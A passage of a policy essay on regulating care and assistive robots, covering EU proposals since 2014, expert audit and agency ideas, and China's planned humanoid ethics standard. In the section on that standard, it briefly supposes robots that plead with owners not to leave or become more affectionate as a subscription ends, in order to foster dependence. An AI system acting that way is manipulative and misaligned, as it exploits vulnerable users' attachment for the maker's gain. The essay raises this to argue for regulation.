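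Consent to recording raises a similar problem. A robot that has been a lonely man's companion for a year can also ask him to leave the bedroom camera on. A data protection authority judging whether his consent is free would normally look at the contract terms and any imbalance of power between him and the company. It has much less experience with consent that someone gives out of affection for the device recording him.

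The best objection to a separate law is that a thorough risk assessment would find both problems. The Machinery Regulation already requires makers to consider psychological stress as well as injury, and lawmakers could add a sentence requiring them to test how the two interact. The objection seems right for the lift, as long as the regulation applies to the robot. It is weaker for the camera, which falls under a different law and authority.

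Most of the known gaps, such as the lack of force limits for frail people and of inspections in private homes, are also unrelated to combined risks. A single framework would need the same experiments and inspectors as the current laws.

The argument supports some way of assessing the robot as a whole, at least for machines like NEO, but not necessarily through a single statute. An extra set of minimum rules or a body that advises several regulators could also do this, and the main proposals differ on which to use.

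### Two proposals from 2014

The EU-funded RoboLaw project published its guidelines in September 2014, covering self-driving cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots. The project's lawyers regarded a robot as legally a product like any other and did not think robots as a class need special treatment. But they thought that what a robot does for people may sometimes justify a special rule.

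For care robots, the guidelines started from users' fundamental rights, especially the right of disabled people to live independently, and went on to liability, insurance and privacy. Starting from that right changes how a rule is judged. A rule that doubles the price of a feeding arm may still look like a success if safety is the only aim, but it seriously sets back independent living, because some people who cannot afford the arm will go on depending on others at every meal.

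Andrea Bertolini, a lawyer on the project, took the idea further for prostheses and suggested shielding their makers from some liability and compensating injured users through a no-fault scheme, because fear of lawsuits could keep useful devices off the market. The same reasoning would apply to exoskeletons. The EU has since made it easier to sue makers instead, and it leaves compensation funds to national governments.

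The guidelines had no legal force, and no EU law on care robots followed. But four months after they appeared, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics, which led to the Parliament's 2017 resolution.

In the United States, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution. The commission would mainly give advice. It would employ engineers, help other agencies and lawmakers, bring together the people concerned with a problem, and submit expert opinions to courts. Calo was concerned that each agency dealt with robots separately and without enough expertise. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars were accelerating by themselves, for example, the road safety regulator had to call in NASA engineers.

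Assistive robots fit this diagnosis well because the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) divide oversight of them. Both agencies need people who understand balance control and machine learning, and it makes little sense for each to build that expertise alone.

The proposal would do less to fill gaps in regulators' powers. Even with a robotics commission's advice on how humanoid robots fall, the CPSC would still have no authority to approve them before sale. Congress has not created the commission.

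### What the European Parliament asked for in 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It asked the Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions it expected robotics and AI to raise in the next 10 to 15 years. It also wanted a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance, and a European agency for robotics and AI to give governments and EU institutions technical, ethical and regulatory advice.

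In two paragraphs on care robots, the Parliament noted that robots for older people were becoming cheaper and more capable, and that they could monitor, assist and stimulate people with dementia or disabilities and keep them company. It warned that replacing people with robots could "dehumanise caring practices", but accepted that robots could take over routine tasks and leave carers more time. Elsewhere it called for special attention to emotional attachment to robots among children, older people and disabled people. In an annex, it advised designers to make sure that people can recognise robots as robots.

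These passages are still sound as statements of principle, but the two paragraphs on care did not ask the Commission to do anything.

Most of the public argument was about a different idea, a proposal to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018. Their objection was reasonable, because an electronic person with no money cannot compensate anybody, and the status might have helped makers avoid paying. By 2020 the Parliament itself had rejected legal personality for AI systems.

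Mahler describes what followed as piecemeal. The Commission appointed expert groups on ethics and liability, then proposed the AI Act and a revision of the machinery law. It never proposed the agency. The nearest equivalent is the AI Office, which it set up in 2024 to concentrate on general-purpose AI models. An agency with engineers who knew about home robots could by now have advised companies on whether a humanoid is a household appliance, even if only a court could settle the question.

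### Minimum rules and an outside audit

Ebers proposes basic rules and an external audit for all robots and AI applications in healthcare, whatever their makers call them. This proposal is more modest than a complete robot law. The auditor would at least verify that the maker's claims are accurate and that the product is safe and effective.

This would substantially change the requirements for three of the test robots. An outside assessor would have to check the leisure exoskeleton and the feeding arm. At present, the exoskeleton's maker can declare for itself that the device complies, and the feeding arm needs no outside check because it is a class I medical device. Paro's maker would have to show an auditor evidence for any claim it made about dementia, and given the weak trial results, it might have to claim less.

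The proposal might not cover NEO, because its maker could say that a housework robot is not a healthcare robot. The dispute over what counts as "medical" would then become one over what counts as "healthcare". Lawmakers could avoid this by borrowing the test of reasonably foreseeable use from the General Product Safety Regulation. Under that test, a humanoid that frail people will predictably lean on would need an audit even if it were advertised only for housework.

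Checking claims also does little when a maker makes no claim that an auditor can test, as when a company sells a robotic cat as "a friend for Grandma." The auditor could still examine safety, but would need a standard for emotional harm, and none exists.

As with impact assessments, small companies would pay the most per robot. If an audit costs €20,000, it adds €400 to the price of each feeding arm for a company that sells 50, but only 20 cents to each robotic cat for a company that sells 100,000. Losing a feeding arm would also harm its user more than losing a robotic cat would. A sensible audit scheme would probably charge small companies less or pay for their audits from public funds.

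Ebers has several further proposals:

- Authorities should set clear criteria for which AI applications need approval before sale.
- Care staff should learn when and how to use robots, and makers should give them enough information to explain a robot to patients.
- Makers and professional care providers should both monitor systems that keep learning after approval.
- Patients should have stronger individual rights, including a way to claim compensation. The AI Act gives them only a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation of some decisions.

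The EU could adopt only part of this, because it has limited powers over health care. EU law could require an audit of the robot, but training for a night nurse would mostly be up to each country.

Compensation is the only one of these areas with clear progress, through the Product Liability Directive. The Commission's plans for medical devices would instead make outside checks fewer and lighter. Ebers also suggested considering sector-specific AI rules for medicine in place of the AI Act's general ones. In 2026 the EU did this for machinery but left medical devices under the AI Act.

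### The case for extending the laws that exist

A law about a particular technology can go out of date before it applies. If the Commission had drafted a robot law straight after the 2017 resolution, the draft would have come more than five years before ChatGPT and more than eight before anybody could order NEO. It might well have included a robot register and electronic personhood but little about remote operators or robots that hold long conversations. Even the AI Act, proposed in 2021, needed a new chapter on general-purpose models before lawmakers passed it. The general duty to sell only safe products avoids this problem because it does not mention any technology.

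But general wording lasts partly because it leaves the difficult decisions, such as how hard a spoon may press, to someone else.

Lawyers would also have to define "robot". The ISO vocabulary standard that Mahler quotes describes a programmed, motorised mechanism with some autonomy that travels, handles objects or positions them. Paro moves its flippers but does none of these things, so it may not count as a robot, while a hospital bed that automatically turns patients to prevent pressure sores may. A smart thermostat arguably fits the Parliament's idea of a "smart robot", which, according to Mahler, required autonomy, some physical form and an ability to adapt to its surroundings, but made learning optional.

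Defining "robot" is less of an obstacle for a narrower law. Mahler also cites Melinda Florina Lohmann, who objects to regulating many types of robot in one law, and a drone and a feeding arm do have little in common. A law on assistive robots could avoid the word "robot" and cover powered products that lift, hold, feed or provide company for people who depend on help. This would include an ordinary patient hoist, which seems right, since a hoist can drop someone too. Some cases would still be hard, such as a smart speaker that an older man chats to all day.

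Cost is a stronger objection to a new law. Florek counted eleven EU laws that may apply to a care robot, and another would make twelve unless it repealed any of them.

A new law would also take a long time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for AI in products are now due to start in August 2028, more than seven years later. On the same timetable, a robot law proposed in early 2027 would apply in 2034. Using existing laws would be faster. Without a new law, the Commission can bring leisure exoskeletons under medical device law and require an outside check for humanoids that count as machines. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the exclusion for household appliances, but the amendment could be a single sentence.

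The Commission has had such powers for years and has not used them for either product, which weakens this case. Each extension also needs an official who notices the problem, and no EU body is responsible for assistive robots as a group. Creating Calo's advisory commission or the Parliament's agency would at least make someone responsible for them.

### Mahler's gradual approach

Mahler treats the Machinery Regulation as a base, with safety as the minimum, that standards, the AI Act and future laws can build on. The Regulation mostly governs how companies manage their own risks, which Mahler calls meta-regulation, but it also sets a few firm requirements, such as those on zones and obstacle detection for mobile machines.

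Mahler recommends introducing rules step by step because of a problem that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. The effects of a technology are hard to predict until many people use it, but by then it is hard to control. Mahler therefore does not yet support a single framework for the use of smart robots, and thinks lawmakers should first see how the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act work in practice. Questions about how people use robots often depend so much on the setting that national or specialised rules may suit them better.

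That advice is sensible for exoskeletons in clinics, where regulators have some experience and injury data. It is less convincing for home humanoids, partly because the law has changed since Mahler wrote in 2024. Mahler notes that the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances, so it provides no basis for regulating a humanoid that counts as one. The AI Act, which Mahler expected to protect fundamental rights, no longer applies directly to most AI in machinery.

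Learning from experience also requires someone to record it, and there is no public record of injuries from assistive robots in European homes. Meanwhile, the number of robots is growing quickly. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) cites a Chinese official as saying that the country built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and would probably pass 100,000 for the year, more than the worldwide projection that Rachman and colleagues cited. Most of these humanoids do not work in care, but a gradual approach would be much safer if the EU started recording accidents before similar numbers reach its homes.

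### China's planned ethics standard for humanoids

China is writing rules specifically for humanoids. Its planned ethical design standard is one of nine mandatory ones. The consultation from 3 to 9 December 2026 is only on the plan to write it, so the final wording could differ a good deal. According to Zhou and Zhang, who summarise the ministry's announcement, the standard would require these things:

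- While it is switched on, a humanoid must continuously indicate that it is a robot.
- It must not induce users to become emotionally dependent, and makers must limit "excessive" emotional companionship.
- The user must actively confirm intimate physical contact.
- One press of a button must turn off the robot's emotional mode.
- Makers must obtain informed consent for data, protect people automatically in private settings, encrypt biometric data, delete data on time, and destroy whatever is left when the robot is scrapped.
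- Each robot must carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

Stan (2026) explains in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the code would let authorities trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. The standard would also set duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Modern Robotics & A.I. relays reports that makers should not put basic safety and care functions behind a paywall, which would matter to an older owner who stops paying a monthly fee.

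Chinese law bans the manufacture, sale and import of products that fail a mandatory national standard. If the ministry adopts these requirements, they will therefore be much firmer than anything the EU has on emotional dependence, and 1X will have to meet them to sell NEO in China.

China's plan would put all nine standards under one product category and one ministry but still divide the risks by subject, so it is not quite the single framework that supporters of a robot law have in mind. Besides the ethics standard, the other eight cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of whole machines. The woman who keeps still because she trusts the robot's voice might be covered by neither the mechanical safety standard nor the ethics standard. The ministry wants at least 100 key standards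 for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Three large manufacturers, Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what their robots can do, but they have an interest in a narrow reading of words like "excessive", as robot companies do on ISO's working groups. A seven-day consultation gives care homes and older people little time to object.

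### What the standard would change for the four robots

NEO is the only one of the four that is a humanoid, so it is the only one the standard would cover.

| Planned requirement | What it would improve for NEO | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Identification as a robot | Little, since NEO looks like a robot | Whether a person is controlling it |
| No inducement of dependence | A ban on designs that encourage attachment | Attachment that grows without any inducement |
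| Confirmation of intimate contact | A chance to refuse before the robot touches someone | What counts as intimate, and who confirms for a person who can't |
| Switch for the emotional mode | A way to stop simulated affection | Who may press it |
| Protection in private settings | Less recording in bedrooms and bathrooms | How a robot can help someone wash without seeing them |

The identification rule deals with people who mistake a machine for a person, but with NEO the opposite mistake is more likely. A woman may think she is alone with a machine when a 1X employee is looking through its cameras, and a constant reminder that NEO is a robot could strengthen that belief. She would be better served by a rule requiring the robot to announce, in words she understands, when a person takes over.

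An assessor could check whether a robot complies with the ban on inducing dependence by looking for particular behaviour, such as pleading with its owner not to leave or becoming more affectionate when a subscription is about to end. That is much easier than measuring attachment itself. But a widower may grow attached to a robot that does none of this, simply because it is there every day, and the standard would probably do nothing for him when the robot breaks down.

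The switch could cause the distress it is meant to prevent. If a son turns off the robot's emotional mode, his mother may feel that a friend has suddenly gone cold. The robot could instead reduce its affection over several weeks, but that would no longer be a one-press switch.

A law limited to humanoid robots would not help people who use feeding arms or exoskeletons. If NEO, a humanoid, learned to feed someone, its maker might have to get the person's consent before the spoon touched their lips, but the maker of a feeding arm that does the same thing all day would have no such duty. Regulating robots by shape would repeat the problem of regulating them by stated purpose, because robots that do the same task could face different rules.

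Paro would also fall outside the standard, although its users are the most likely to become attached to their robot. A company could put a humanoid's companion software into a furry animal and avoid the rules on body shape. Other Chinese rules might still apply, since the Chinese government acted against emotional dependence on chatbots earlier in 2026.

China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines on 30 November 2026 that cover intelligent robots of any shape. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call on developers of robots for children, older people and disabled people to prevent over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. People must also be able to interrupt a robot or take control of it. These principles would suit Paro better than the humanoid standard does, but they are guidance for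 research and development, and Xinhua mentions no penalties.

The same guidelines require a prominent marker that identifies the product as a robot, and they forbid robots to conceal that they are not human. The second rule does not address the confusion Paro causes, because the people it misleads take it for a live animal. The marker may not help them either, since someone with advanced dementia is unlikely to read a label on its fur.
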